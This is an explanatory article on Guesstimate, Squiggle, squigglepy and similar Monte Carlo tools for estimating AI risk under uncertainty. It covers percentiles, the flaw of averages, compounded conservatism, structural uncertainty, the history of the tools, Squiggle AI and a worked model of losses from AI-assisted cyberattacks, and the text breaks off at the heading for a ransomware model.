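# Guesstimate, Squiggle and similar tools for estimating AI risk under uncertainty

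## Why estimate with ranges instead of single numbers

Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet, and Squiggle, a small programming language, are tools for calculating with uncertain quantities. A cell in an ordinary spreadsheet holds one number, but in these tools the user can enter a range, such as 2 to 8, and get a spread of possible values, some more probable than others. Forecasters use both, along with similar tools such as squigglepy (a Python library) and Analytica (a commercial modelling package), to estimate when AI systems will reach a given capability and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The arithmetic is simple, but the output is easy to misread without a few terms from statistics.

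### Distributions, percentiles and averages

A point estimate is a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as 40 minutes for a drive. A distribution is a list or curve of possible values with the probability of each. For a fair die, it is six values with a probability of one in six each. Most quantities worth estimating have no such simple list, so people describe them with percentiles. For a commute, only 5% of trips are shorter than the 5th percentile, and only 5% are longer than the 95th. The range between those two percentiles is the 90% range. A commuter who gives 30 to 55 minutes as a 90% range expects about one trip in ten to fall outside it. In an example from Guesstimate's documentation, a user who doubts that Boston has exactly 100,000 pianos can enter a range of 85,000 to 150,000.

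Two kinds of average matter: the median, which half the probability lies below, and the mean, which is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. For a single die, both are 3.5. They differ when the high values can lie much further from the middle than the low ones. Suppose the buyer of an old house estimates hidden repairs at $100 to $10,000, and thinks the bill is about as likely to be ten times above $1,000 as ten times below it. That belief fits a lognormal distribution, which has only positive values and a long upper tail, and whose logarithm follows the bell curve. The median bill is $1,000. The mean is about $2,700 because a few very large bills pull it up, and roughly three-quarters of the probability lies below it.

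Combining distributions by algebra soon gets laborious. Monte Carlo sampling avoids the algebra by drawing a random value for each input, computing the result, recording it, and repeating the process thousands of times. For example, someone could estimate the distribution of the product of two dice by throwing a pair 5,000 times and tallying the products. The share of throws that give 12 estimates the probability of 12, and the whole tally approximates the distribution.

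### Two shortcuts that fail

People without such a tool usually multiply their best guesses, or multiply all the low ends to get a lowest case and all the high ends to get a highest case. FlowingData, a data visualisation site, called both methods "quite incorrect" in a post about Guesstimate.

Multiplying the averages of independent inputs gives the correct average of their product, but it doesn't show how the possible results are distributed. For example, the average roll of one die is 3.5, and the average product of two dice is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. The products range from 1 to 36, and 23 of the 36 equally likely throws give a product below 12.25.

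Multiplying single numbers can at least give the right average, but other formulas can get even the average wrong. For example, if two dishes cook at the same time, each for ten minutes per pip on its own die, each dish takes 35 minutes on average. Dinner takes nearly 45 minutes on average, because it isn't ready until the slower dish is done. The best-known illustration of the problem comes from *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002), in which a statistician drowns in a river that is three feet deep on average. Savage also describes a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic because average monthly demand is 5,000. In a slow month the surplus spoils, and in a busy month the company has nothing extra to sell, so average profit is lower than the profit at average demand. The *Flaw of Averages Trilogy*, a set of example models on the same theme, lists this result alongside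 the example of a project that finishes late.

Single-number estimates become more misleading as the number of inputs grows, especially when some inputs could be close to zero. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. Its users nearly always give each factor a point estimate. In the paper's toy version, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the probability that it has none is around 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Monte Carlo sampling from the full ranges puts that probability at 21%.

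Both calculations have the same mean, 100 inhabited stars. But fewer than one draw in five reaches that figure, and the median draw gives about nine. A minority of crowded galaxies raises the average, while many draws have almost no inhabited stars. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that giving a point estimate for a factor implies complete certainty about it. Even if a person means the number only as a best guess, the calculation uses it as if it were certain. However, the 21% is only as reliable as the intervals behind it. If each interval is narrowed to between 0.05 and 0.15, with the same midpoint, the chance of an empty galaxy drops well below 1%.

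The paper also includes a less artificial version, which randomly recombines other researchers' published estimates for each factor of the real equation. The resulting number of civilisations had a mean of 53 million, a median of 100, and a 30% chance of being below one. A single "best guess" drawn from that spread could be anywhere from below one to tens of millions or more.

The second shortcut errs the other way and exaggerates the spread. A twenty-sided die shows a one 5% of the time, but two such dice both show a one in only 1 throw out of 400. Similarly, taking the low end of every input assumes that several unlikely values occur together, which is much less likely than any one of them occurring if the inputs are independent.

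Say that volunteers have to clear a footpath that is 2 to 8 kilometres long, at 2 to 8 hours of work per kilometre, both lognormal 90% ranges. The median job is 16 hours. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives 4 to 64 hours. The true 90% range of the product is about 6 to 43 hours, and the figures of 4 and 64 sit at its 1st and 99th percentiles. (They are not as rare as 1 in 400, because a very short path at a middling pace can also take under 4 hours.) More inputs make it worse:

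| Independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs | Chance that every input is below its 5th percentile | Chance that the result is below the product of the 5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 8,500 |

Risk analysts knew about this effect long before anyone applied it to AI. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) showed that combining cautious upper values for several independent inputs gives a still more extreme value for the risk. The size of the gap depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is relative to the others, and which percentile the analyst picks. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) measured the effect by the percentile at which the multiplied figure actually falls and by the ratio of that figure to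 the correct value at the intended percentile. In the footpath example, the multiplied figure falls at the 99th percentile and the ratio is 1.5. With five inputs as uncertain as those two, the ratio is nearly 7.

The effect was large in some of the published analyses that Cullen re-examined and minor in others. It is small when one input accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, because there is little to compound. It also shrinks when inputs tend to be high together (longer paths might also be more overgrown). According to *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995), Monte Carlo sampling that ignores such correlations can give overly optimistic answers.

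### Why AI risk invites these tools

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the fire records an insurer can use to estimate the chance of a house fire, and the AI systems in question may not exist yet. Analysts therefore fall back on expert elicitation, formal procedures for collecting and combining the judgements of people who know the field. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists expert elicitation as the method for estimating probabilities without data, and Monte Carlo simulation as the way to carry the uncertainty through the model.

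Experts who answer honestly give wide ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore asks each expert for a best guess and a confidence interval on every quantity, and has the experts discuss their answers to curb overconfidence. Two careful people could differ by a factor of ten or a hundred on quantities such as the number of groups that would attempt an AI-assisted attack, or the loss from a successful one. With inputs that wide, the mean and median differ, as they did for the repair bill, and a product of best guesses is least informative.

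The questions can also be split into parts that are easier to estimate. Hardly anyone could put a sensible number on "annual losses from AI-assisted cybercrime" directly, but someone who has investigated break-ins can give a range for how often a particular step of an attack works, and someone else can give one for the cost of the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, divides the risk into scenarios and each attack into steps, estimates the risk with little or no AI involved, and then estimates how much AI adds to each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in that last step, and Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates.

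Putting a range around an expert's bad guess doesn't make it a good one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the fields where AI might do harm. It leaves open whether even superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack. The tools only keep the arithmetic from adding more errors and show each guess so that someone who knows better can change it.

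### Doubt about values and doubt about the model

A traveller might estimate how long a trip to the airport will take using separate ranges for the drive, parking and the security queue. Monte Carlo sampling will combine the three ranges correctly, but the result won't account for a bridge closure that forces the traveller to take the train, because the model doesn't include that possibility.

Ranges express doubt about the values in a model, but they don't capture structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which quantities belong in the model and how they combine. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) defines structural uncertainty as the limited ability of a model's equations to represent the real world. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) adds that a good outcome inside the model does not ensure a good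 one outside it. In AI risk, the gap between the model and the world can be very large. For example, an estimate that multiplies the probabilities of five steps towards catastrophe leaves out any route that skips the third step, and widening the five ranges will not add that route. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that its experts' intervals express their uncertainty only "within the bounds of the model".

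Guesstimate and Squiggle automatically carry uncertainty about input values through a calculation, but they account for uncertainty about the model's structure only if the user writes in the alternatives. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (2019), which concerns health models, recommends turning every source of uncertainty into a parameter with its own distribution. To do this for structure, a user could write two formulas for the same result and add an input that picks the first in 70% of draws and the second in the rest. The output then reflects uncertainty about which formula is right. The 70% is itself a guess, and the output still leaves out any formula that nobody thought of.

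### Where the tools came from

Ozzie Gooen, a web developer, announced the public beta of Guesstimate on 30 December 2015. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members make many rough estimates as they try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Gooen (2015), in *Guesstimate*, observed that the inputs to such estimates are often very uncertain, but people rarely calculate the uncertainty of the output. Monte Carlo methods could do this, but he wrote that the available software was mostly expensive Excel plug-ins and statistical programming packages, which were hard to learn and poorly suited to sharing. He therefore made Guesstimate free, designed it to look like a spreadsheet, and let anyone open and alter a public model.

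In *A new data journalism tool* (Online Journalism Blog, 2016), Gooen traced the idea to engineering and said that uncertainty kept people from optimising business, political and personal decisions in the same way. Early users estimated project costs and server loads, and one parent modelled how long it takes to get ready for preschool. One reader replied to the announcement with a model of how much one more AI safety researcher would reduce the risk of extinction. Another thought the final range in one of the political examples was suspiciously narrow, possibly because its author had entered some uncertain inputs as single numbers. Gooen agreed that the range looked narrow.

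Squiggle grew out of Gooen's dissatisfaction with Guesstimate. In an August 2020 talk, Gooen called the new project "Guesstimate: The Language" and said Guesstimate's main limitation was its lack of functions. A function here takes an input, such as a year, and returns a distribution. Without functions, other people have to edit a model of one person's cycling risk by hand before they can use it. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Gooen had started in 2019, released an early version of Squiggle in 2022, described as "Guesstimate as a programming language". The developers wanted outsiders to be able to audit models without buying expensive software, and they advised against relying on Squiggle where precision was critical.

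Both tools still work, but their development has largely stopped. In June 2026 Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI will keep running Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the website where people share Squiggle models, without major changes. It has funding for at least four years of upkeep.

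## The tools and how they calculate

Guesstimate, Squiggle and their relatives look different on the screen, but most of them do Monte Carlo sampling in the same way. They keep a long list of random draws for every uncertain quantity and do arithmetic on the lists one position at a time. Take the footpath from the previous section, which is 2 to 8 kilometres long and needs 2 to 8 hours of work per kilometre. The first three draws might look like this:

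| Draw | Length (km) | Hours per km | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |

The total is a list as well, and the tool sorts it to find the median and the other percentiles.

The order of the values in each list also matters. Suppose another cell calculates the cost of gravel from the length of the path. Its first entry uses 3.1 kilometres and its second uses 6.4, as in the labour calculation, so a longer path costs more in both labour and gravel. If the software doesn't keep the entries in the same order, it will combine the labour for one path with the gravel for another.

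### Guesstimate

A Guesstimate user types a range such as `2 to 8` into a cell, and formulas in other cells can refer to it, as in Excel. The shapes available for a typed range include the normal distribution (the bell curve), the lognormal, and the uniform, in which every value between the two ends is equally likely. According to Guesstimate's *Introduction*, people who have data can paste it in as a list instead. Someone who has asked thirty piano tuners how many pianos they service can enter the thirty answers without choosing a distribution shape.

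Guesstimate draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain cell and multiplies two such cells sample by sample, as in the table above. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes 5,000 as enough for most estimates without slowing the system down, and mentions a variable number only as a future possibility. 5,000 samples are plenty for finding a median, but an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will turn up in only about five of them, so its estimated frequency will be rough.

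Guesstimate doesn't save the changes that visitors make to a public model, and private models require a paid plan. Its main limit is model size. Squiggle's developers, who also run Guesstimate, consider it great for small models but liable to break down on larger ones. For more rigorous work, its FAQ recommends experimenting in Guesstimate first and then rebuilding the best model in Crystal Ball, Oracle's add-in for Excel.

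### Squiggle

In Squiggle, the footpath model is three lines of text:

```
length = 2 to 8
hoursPerKm = 2 to 8
length * hoursPerKm
```

Squiggle's *Dist* reference page defines `2 to 8` as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at 2 and its 95th at 8. A lognormal has only positive values, so `to` rejects zero and negative numbers, which can break old models. An example from Squiggle's 2022 launch gave New York's yearly population growth as `-0.01 to 0.05`, which an author would now have to write as `normal({p5: -0.01, p95: 0.05})`.

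QURI's *Squiggle 0.7.0* introduced ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile and from the 25th to the 75th, as alternatives to the 5th to the 95th. The 25th to 75th range suits forecasters who find it easier to name a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. Squiggle also has a `mixture` function for beliefs that no single distribution fits. For example, `mixture(2 to 8, 20 to 40, [0.7, 0.3])` draws from the first range 70% of the time and from the second 30%. This is a convenient way to express doubt about which of two formulas is right, as in the 70% example at the end of the discussion of structural uncertainty.

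Squiggle draws 1,000 samples by default, fewer than Guesstimate. The developers advised raising the number for final results and used a million samples for the charts in their launch announcement.

Because a Squiggle model is plain text, people can also compare versions of it with ordinary programming tools, which is harder to do with spreadsheets. *What is estimational programming*, an essay on the ideas behind Squiggle, gives the example of two people who each write their worldview as a Squiggle file and then have software list the lines that differ.

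Squiggle's *Introduction* warns that the language is slow on large models, has limited scientific features and is likely to contain mathematical bugs. It also notes that non-programmers will generally find Guesstimate easier. An early version of Squiggle's *Known Bugs* warned that much of the mathematics was imprecise and could cause significant errors, such as when a mixture combines distributions with very different means.

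### Formula, curve or list of samples

Squiggle can store a distribution in three ways, and the choice affects accuracy as well as speed. The first is a formula, which Squiggle calls symbolic and which consists only of the distribution's name and parameters. If the algebra is known, calculations on formulas are instant and exact. For example, the product of two independent lognormals is another lognormal, so Squiggle can calculate the 90% range for the footpath (about 6 to 43 hours) without random draws. For most combinations, such as a lognormal plus a uniform, no simple formula exists.

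The software can also store a distribution as a curve, which Squiggle calls a "point set." It picks a series of values along the horizontal axis and records the height of the curve at each. Squiggle needs this form to score a forecast against what happened and to perform operations on the heights themselves.

The last form, now the default, is a list of samples, or "sample set", like the columns in the table above. `normal(5, 2)` produces a list of samples, while `Sym.normal(5, 2)` produces the formula. Squiggle converts between forms automatically when a function requires it, and each conversion loses some information.

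The form matters most when a variable appears twice in a calculation. *FOLK WISDOM*, a set of notes on writing this kind of model in the C programming language, gives a short example:

```
a = 1 to 10
b = 2 * a
c = b / a
```

In ordinary algebra, `c` is 2. A list of samples gives the same answer, because the software divides each entry of `b` by the entry of `a` that produced it. But a formula for `b` records only that `b` is lognormal with a 90% range of 2 to 20, not that it came from `a`. If the software treats `a` and `b` as unrelated, `c` has a median of 2 and a 90% range from about 0.4 to 10. According to the notes, the code is ambiguous in both Squiggle and squigglepy.

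A Squiggle user calculated a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and got −0.023 instead of the correct answer, 1. A variance can never be negative. In the discussion *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables*, the user suspected that Squiggle was treating the two uses of `x` as separate variables. That would explain the result, because multiplying the deviations of two unrelated variables gives positive and negative products that average about zero, give or take some numerical error. Someone replied that Squiggle couldn't keep track of repeated uses of the same variable when it was stored as a formula or a curve, and recommended converting it to a list of samples first.

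That exchange concerned an older version. Now that lists are the default, a model written in the ordinary way should give the right answer, and the risk remains mainly for users who choose the `Sym.` forms. Users can still break the link by accident. Typing `1 to 10` in two places for the same quantity creates two separate lists. Truncating a distribution at some maximum can also break the link, because Squiggle discards the draws above the maximum and refills the list by drawing at random from the rest, so the entries no longer line up with those of other variables. A user can test for this by dividing one version of the quantity by the other, such as the truncated list by the original, and checking whether the result is exactly 1. Any other result means the link is broken.

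### Python, Analytica and Excel

Squigglepy is for people who work in Python and want Squiggle's way of writing ranges alongside their usual data tools. `sq.to(2, 8)` defines a range, and `sq.sample` draws from it, with the number of draws as an option. One example in *Squigglepy*, the package's description, estimates the number of piano tuners in New York with 1,000 draws. Another uses a range of −0.01 to 0.05 for population growth. Squiggle's own `to` no longer allows that range, so a model copied from one tool to the other may not run.

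Squigglepy is useful only to people who program, and they have to take more care with repeated variables. Each call to `sq.sample` makes a fresh draw, so a program that samples the path length once for the labour and again for the gravel will use two different lengths in the same run. The programmer has to draw the length once, store the number and use it in both places. The package also has a method for correlating two inputs, which Squiggle's users have had to improvise.

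Analytica, made by Lumina Decision Systems, shows a model as a diagram. Each quantity is a box, and arrows run from the inputs to whatever depends on them. The user opens a box and enters a formula or a distribution, for example a lognormal with a given median and spread. Analytica then does Monte Carlo sampling with as many draws as the user asks for, and every box that depends on an input uses the same draws of it. It also handles tables well. If one input is a list of ten countries, everything that depends on it becomes a list of ten results without further programming. The diagram helps with large models, because a reviewer can see what depends on what before reading any formulas. But Analytica is commercial software, which makes it harder for outsiders to open and alter a published model.

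Crystal Ball and its competitor @RISK add Monte Carlo sampling to Excel. The user assigns a distribution to a cell, and the add-in recalculates the whole workbook many times, drawing a new random value for that cell each time. Every cell holds one number during each recalculation, so a cell that feeds two formulas has the same value in both. These add-ins suit an organisation that already has a detailed workbook and wants to know how uncertain its final result is, but they require Excel and aren't free.

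### Carrying beliefs forward and updating them on data

All these tools mainly calculate forwards. The user states beliefs about the inputs, and the software works out what they imply for the result. Bayesian inference works backwards, using an observation to update beliefs about the inputs. According to its *Introduction*, Squiggle does not support this.

The footpath example shows what that rules out. The volunteers' median estimate was 16 hours' work. Suppose the job took 40, and they want to revise their estimate of the path's length, which they never measured. A result that far above the median suggests that the path was longer than expected, that each kilometre took more work, or both. Bayesian inference calculates how much to revise each estimate. The median estimate for the length rises from 4 kilometres to 6.3, and its 90% range moves from 2–8 to about 3.9–10.3. The estimate for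 hours per kilometre changes by the same amount, because the volunteers were equally unsure about both.

The two inputs are also no longer independent. Their product has to be 40, so if the path was 8 kilometres long, the work took 5 hours per kilometre, and if it was 5 kilometres long, the work took 8 hours per kilometre. Before the job, knowing one input would not have helped to estimate the other.

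A Squiggle model has no place to enter the 40 hours. The author could replace the result with 40, but the ranges for length and pace would not change. One workaround is to generate many draws and keep only those with a total close to 40. About 50 of Guesstimate's 5,000 draws would land between 39 and 41 hours, which is enough for a rough answer. A second, equally surprising observation would leave one draw or none.

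Stan and PyMC (a Python library) are probabilistic programming languages designed for this problem. They have no equivalent of `2 to 8`, so the user must choose a distribution and its parameters, in this case a lognormal with parameters 1.39 and 0.42, and then specify how the data depend on the inputs. The software moves step by step through possible combinations of inputs and spends most of its time on those that fit both the prior beliefs and the data, instead of drawing blindly and discarding most of the results. By default, Stan runs four such searches and keeps 1,000 draws from each.

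Probabilistic languages can also calculate forwards. PyMC, for example, has a function that draws from the prior beliefs alone. Squiggle's developers say they designed it for intuitive estimates, whereas probabilistic languages are mostly for analysing large datasets. They also wanted newcomers to be able to read and check a model. When Squiggle came out, it could start a small model in under a tenth of a second, while many probabilistic languages needed ten seconds or more.

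For much of AI risk there is little data to update on, so forward calculation is often the only option. Forecasts of AI capabilities are different, because new test results arrive every few months. Squiggle doesn't update a forecast on these results, so its author has to decide what each one means and edit the ranges by hand. Two authors who start from the same model may edit it quite differently.

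### Squiggle AI and other models written by language models

Even experts in a subject often make mistakes in these models or struggle with the programming. In response, QURI released a tool called Squiggle AI on Squiggle Hub in early 2025. The user describes a question in ordinary words, and a language model writes the Squiggle code.

The language model goes through four steps:

1. It writes a first version of the program, including some tests.
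2. It repairs errors, repeating this until the code runs.
3. It looks at the results and changes the model if a test fails or an output seems suspicious.
4. It improves the notes and the layout.

The user chooses how many times to repeat the last two steps, and can skip them. Language models had been trained on little Squiggle code and tended to write it incorrectly, so QURI gave them a long description of the language and a list of common errors. At launch, a complete run took 20 seconds to 3 minutes, cost 10 to 35 cents, and usually produced 100 to 200 lines of code. A second mode, "Improve", repairs or changes existing code. Squiggle AI doesn't search the web, so any data has to come from the user or from the language model's training.

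The repair step fixes mistakes in the code, but code can run without errors and still contain an absurd range. In the third step, the same language model that chose the ranges checks whether the results look suspicious, so it may well miss its own mistakes.

QURI had no quantitative measure of Squiggle AI's quality at launch, partly because it is hard to say what the correct answer to a cost-effectiveness question is. Its evidence came from use. Gooen's own time to build a model fell from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. About 20 people attended three workshops and strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing code by hand, and 30 people outside the team had run it 168 times in recent months. These results show that the tool is quick and that people like it, but they provide almost no evidence about whether its answers are good. QURI warned that the outputs tend to be overconfident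 and can leave out crucial factors, and told users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions.

In one of QURI's own published examples, Squiggle AI, asked about the costs and benefits of taboo activities for a teenager, estimated that smoking would bring $500 to $2,000 a year in positive social capital. QURI called this clearly overconfident. The range spans only a factor of four, though hardly anyone would know how to measure the quantity. It also rules out the possibility that smoking makes a teenager less popular. Squiggle makes this mistake easy, because `500 to 2000` excludes negative values.

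Another example put the probability of an "AGI Manhattan Project" (a crash programme to build AI with human-level general abilities) within a decade at 24%. A program calculated this figure, but from inputs that a language model supplied. QURI noted that separate runs on the same question often produce very different results, so it recommended generating two to four models for each question. If the models disagree, the user learns that the answer depends on choices that a single run would have hidden. The user learns less if they agree, because all the runs may have missed the same thing.

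Later updates brought better language models, but without a proper test of accuracy. QURI switched first to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write programs of around 500 lines, and later to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. It reported "meaningful improvements in code generation" from initial testing. Newer models may do better, but a longer program that runs the first time can still contain a bad guess. QURI also ran a $300 competition to encourage people to experiment with AI and rough estimation.

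People can also ask a general chatbot to write the model in Python, or give it Squiggle's documentation and ask for Squiggle code. QURI considered Python more powerful but less convenient for this purpose, because the results are less interactive than in Squiggle's editor. Squiggle's advantage may be shrinking. In the discussion of *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen wrote that more powerful language models had changed the trade-offs around decision tools, and he was unsure whether Squiggle offered enough to build a large company on. If a chatbot can write and explain the Python, a simple special-purpose language matters less to the person asking, but it still helps someone who wants to check the result, because a short Squiggle program is easier to read than the equivalent Python.

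### Versions and upkeep in 2026

Guesstimate runs in the browser, so everyone has the same version. Squiggle has numbered releases, and the latest that QURI had announced by January 2026 was 0.10.0, which took six months to develop and improved support for projects made up of several models. In 2022 the developers expected to reach version 1.0 within 20 months, but they didn't, and the move to maintenance mode makes it unlikely that they will.

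Under that arrangement, QURI has a couple of part-time contractors and no full-time employees. The contractors will apply security updates and, when they can, review other people's contributions. This hardly matters for a small model. But nobody has promised to fix the remaining mathematical bugs, so someone planning a large model should keep a copy of the code, the version number and the number of samples.

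QURI's promise covers Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub but not squigglepy, whose code is in a repository owned by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Because squigglepy is a Python package, users can keep a particular version installed, which protects a finished model from later changes to the package. Analytica and the Excel add-ins depend on the companies that sell them. Stan and PyMC are open-source projects with their own developers, independent of QURI.

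| Job | Tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A quick estimate to share with people who don't program | Guesstimate | Always 5,000 draws; hard to manage when the model grows |
| A forecast for each of many years, or a model for others to check and reuse | Squiggle | Slow on large models; no updating on data |
| An estimate that forms part of a larger data analysis | squigglepy | Requires Python; easy to draw the same quantity twice by mistake |
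| A large model that reviewers need to see as a diagram | Analytica | Commercial software, so fewer outsiders can alter the model |
| Adding uncertainty to an existing Excel workbook | Crystal Ball or @RISK | Requires Excel and a paid add-in |
| Learning about the inputs from observations | Stan or PyMC | Harder to learn; slower to start |
| A first draft from a description in ordinary words | Squiggle AI | Overconfident ranges; no published measure of accuracy |

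## Building a model step by step, with a worked example of AI-related losses

People build these models in much the same way in every tool. They define a quantity, split it into parts, give each part a 90% range and a distribution shape, write a formula to combine them, run the model, and read off the percentiles and the mean. An invented model of yearly losses from AI-assisted cyber attacks needs only a few lines of Squiggle. Published models follow the same steps with far more inputs.

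### Defining the quantity and splitting it

"Losses from AI" is too vague to estimate. One person might count only the ransoms that companies pay to hackers, while another adds repairs, lost sales and losses from every scam email that a chatbot helped to write. Their totals could differ a thousandfold even if they agreed on the facts. A usable definition gives the place, the period, the unit and the evidence that would settle the question. This example estimates the total dollar cost of computer break-ins to organisations in one country during 2027, counting only those in which investigators find that the attacker used an AI system. Someone could calculate the figure from the investigators' reports in 2028.

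The total splits into three parts:

yearly losses = incidents per year × organisations hit per incident × loss per organisation

Checking the units is a quick way to catch an error in the formula, because the result must be in dollars per year. Incidents per year times organisations per incident gives organisations per year, and multiplying that by dollars per organisation gives dollars per year.

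The last two parts are averages, so their ranges should describe uncertainty about the average. One bakery might lose $2,000 and one hospital $20 million, but the average over hundreds of victims varies much less. A modeler who enters the spread among individual victims will get some draws in which every victim loses as much as the hospital.

### Giving each part a range and a shape

People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so it helps to estimate the two ends of a range before the middle. To test whether a 90% range is wide enough, the modeler can imagine choosing between two bets for the same prize. The first wins if the true value falls inside the range, and the second wins if a ten-sided die shows anything but a one. If the modeler would rather bet on the die, the range is too narrow.

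Suppose the author settles on 1 to 100 incidents a year, 1 to 100 organisations per incident, and losses of $10,000 to $1 million per organisation. Many distributions fit each range, so the author also has to choose a shape. For incidents, a normal distribution with its 5th percentile at 1 and its 95th at 100 has a median of 50.5 and puts nearly 5% of the probability below zero. A lognormal with the same percentiles has a median of 10 and no negative values, so it suits an author whose middle estimate is about 10.

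Squiggle turns `1 to 100` into a lognormal automatically, but many other tools ask for the two parameters, μ and σ. They are the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the quantity's natural logarithm. For a 90% range from a to b:

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29

The logarithm follows a bell curve, which is symmetrical, so its mean lies halfway between ln a and ln b. On any bell curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean, or 3.29 apart, which is why the formula for σ divides by 3.29. The footpath range of 2 to 8 gives μ = 1.39 and σ = 0.42, the parameters in the earlier Stan example.

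The median of the lognormal is e<sup>μ</sup>, which equals the square root of a × b. Authors can check the shape by comparing this median with the value they consider the middle. If the two are far apart, they should change a or b or choose another shape.

### Running the model and reading the result

In Squiggle, the model looks like this:

```
incidents = 1 to 100
orgsPerIncident = 1 to 100
lossPerOrg = 10000 to 1000000
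yearlyLoss = incidents * orgsPerIncident * lossPerOrg
[quantile(yearlyLoss, 0.05), quantile(yearlyLoss, 0.5),
 quantile(yearlyLoss, 0.95), mean(yearlyLoss)]
```

The last two lines ask for the 5th percentile, the median, the 95th percentile and the mean. All three inputs are lognormal and, in this version, independent, so the exact answers are also easy to work out by hand:

| Quantity | μ | σ | 90% range | Median | Mean |
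|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1 to 100 | 10 | 26.6 |
| Organisations per incident | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1 to 100 | 10 | 26.6 |
| Loss per organisation | 11.51 | 1.40 | $10,000 to $1 million | $100,000 | $266,000 |
| Yearly losses | 16.12 | 2.42 | $185,000 to $540 million | $10 million | $189 million |

Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, so the product's μ is the sum of the three values of μ, 16.12. The median is therefore e<sup>16.12</sup>, or $10 million, which is also 10 × 10 × $100,000.

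For independent quantities, the squares of the standard deviations add up, so σ for the result is the square root of 3 × 1.40², or 2.42. The 95th percentile is 1.645 × 2.42 = 3.99 above the mean on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the median by e<sup>3.99</sup>, or 54, gives $540 million. Dividing the median by 54 gives the 5th percentile, $185,000.

Multiplying the low ends and the high ends would have given $10,000 to $10 billion, which exaggerates the spread as it did for the footpath. The top of the correct range is still about 2,900 times its bottom. The range would be even wider if the inputs tended to be high together.

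The output also gives the probability of passing any particular threshold. For example, about 3% of the draws are above $1 billion.

### Why the mean is 19 times the median

The mean of a lognormal is its median multiplied by e<sup>σ²/2</sup>. Each of the three inputs has a σ of 1.40, which gives a multiplier of 2.66. The number of incidents, for example, has a median of 10 and a mean of 26.6. Because the means of independent inputs multiply, the three multipliers combine to 18.9. The median of the product is $10 million, so its mean is $189 million.

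The average annual loss is higher than the median because bad years raise it more than good years lower it. With a median of $10 million, a year ten times worse costs $90 million more than the median, while an equally likely year ten times better costs only $9 million less.

The worst 1% of draws contribute more than half of the mean, and the worst 5% contribute 78%. Without the worst 1%, the mean falls from $189 million to about $88 million. About 89% of draws are below the full mean, so losses in most years would be much lower than the "average". The mean is also the least stable number in the output, and it can differ a lot between runs with Squiggle's default of 1,000 draws.

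The width of the ranges therefore matters as much as their midpoints. Suppose a second author agrees with all three medians but is more confident and so narrows each range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 25: 2 to 50 incidents, 2 to 50 organisations, and $20,000 to $500,000. The median result stays at $10 million, but the mean drops from $189 million to $42 million.

### Rival hypotheses and probabilities

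A single range is a poor description of two competing stories. Suppose the author thinks AI will probably only help attackers with small tasks, but sees a 20% chance that criminals get a tool that carries out whole attacks on its own, which would make incidents 100 times more common. A mixture keeps both possibilities:

```
incidents = mixture(1 to 100, 100 to 10000, [0.8, 0.2])
```

With the other inputs unchanged, the median loss doubles to about $20 million, while the mean rises 21-fold to $3.9 billion. Nearly all of the new mean comes from a hypothesis that the author considers unlikely. A reader who sees only the $3.9 billion can't tell that it depends on the 20%, so the author should publish the results for each hypothesis as well.

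Probabilities need a shape that stays between 0 and 1. If the author replaces incidents with attempted attacks, the formula needs an extra input, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Entering `0.2 to 0.9` would produce a lognormal, and about 3% of its draws would be above 1. One solution is a beta distribution, which can't go outside those limits. Another is to put the range on the odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

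```
odds = 0.25 to 9
successProbability = odds / (1 + odds)
```

Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 0.25 and 9. Odds can take any positive value, so a lognormal suits them. The second line converts each draw back into a probability. The 90% range is still 0.2 to 0.9, and the median is 0.6.

### A full-scale model of ransomware attacks

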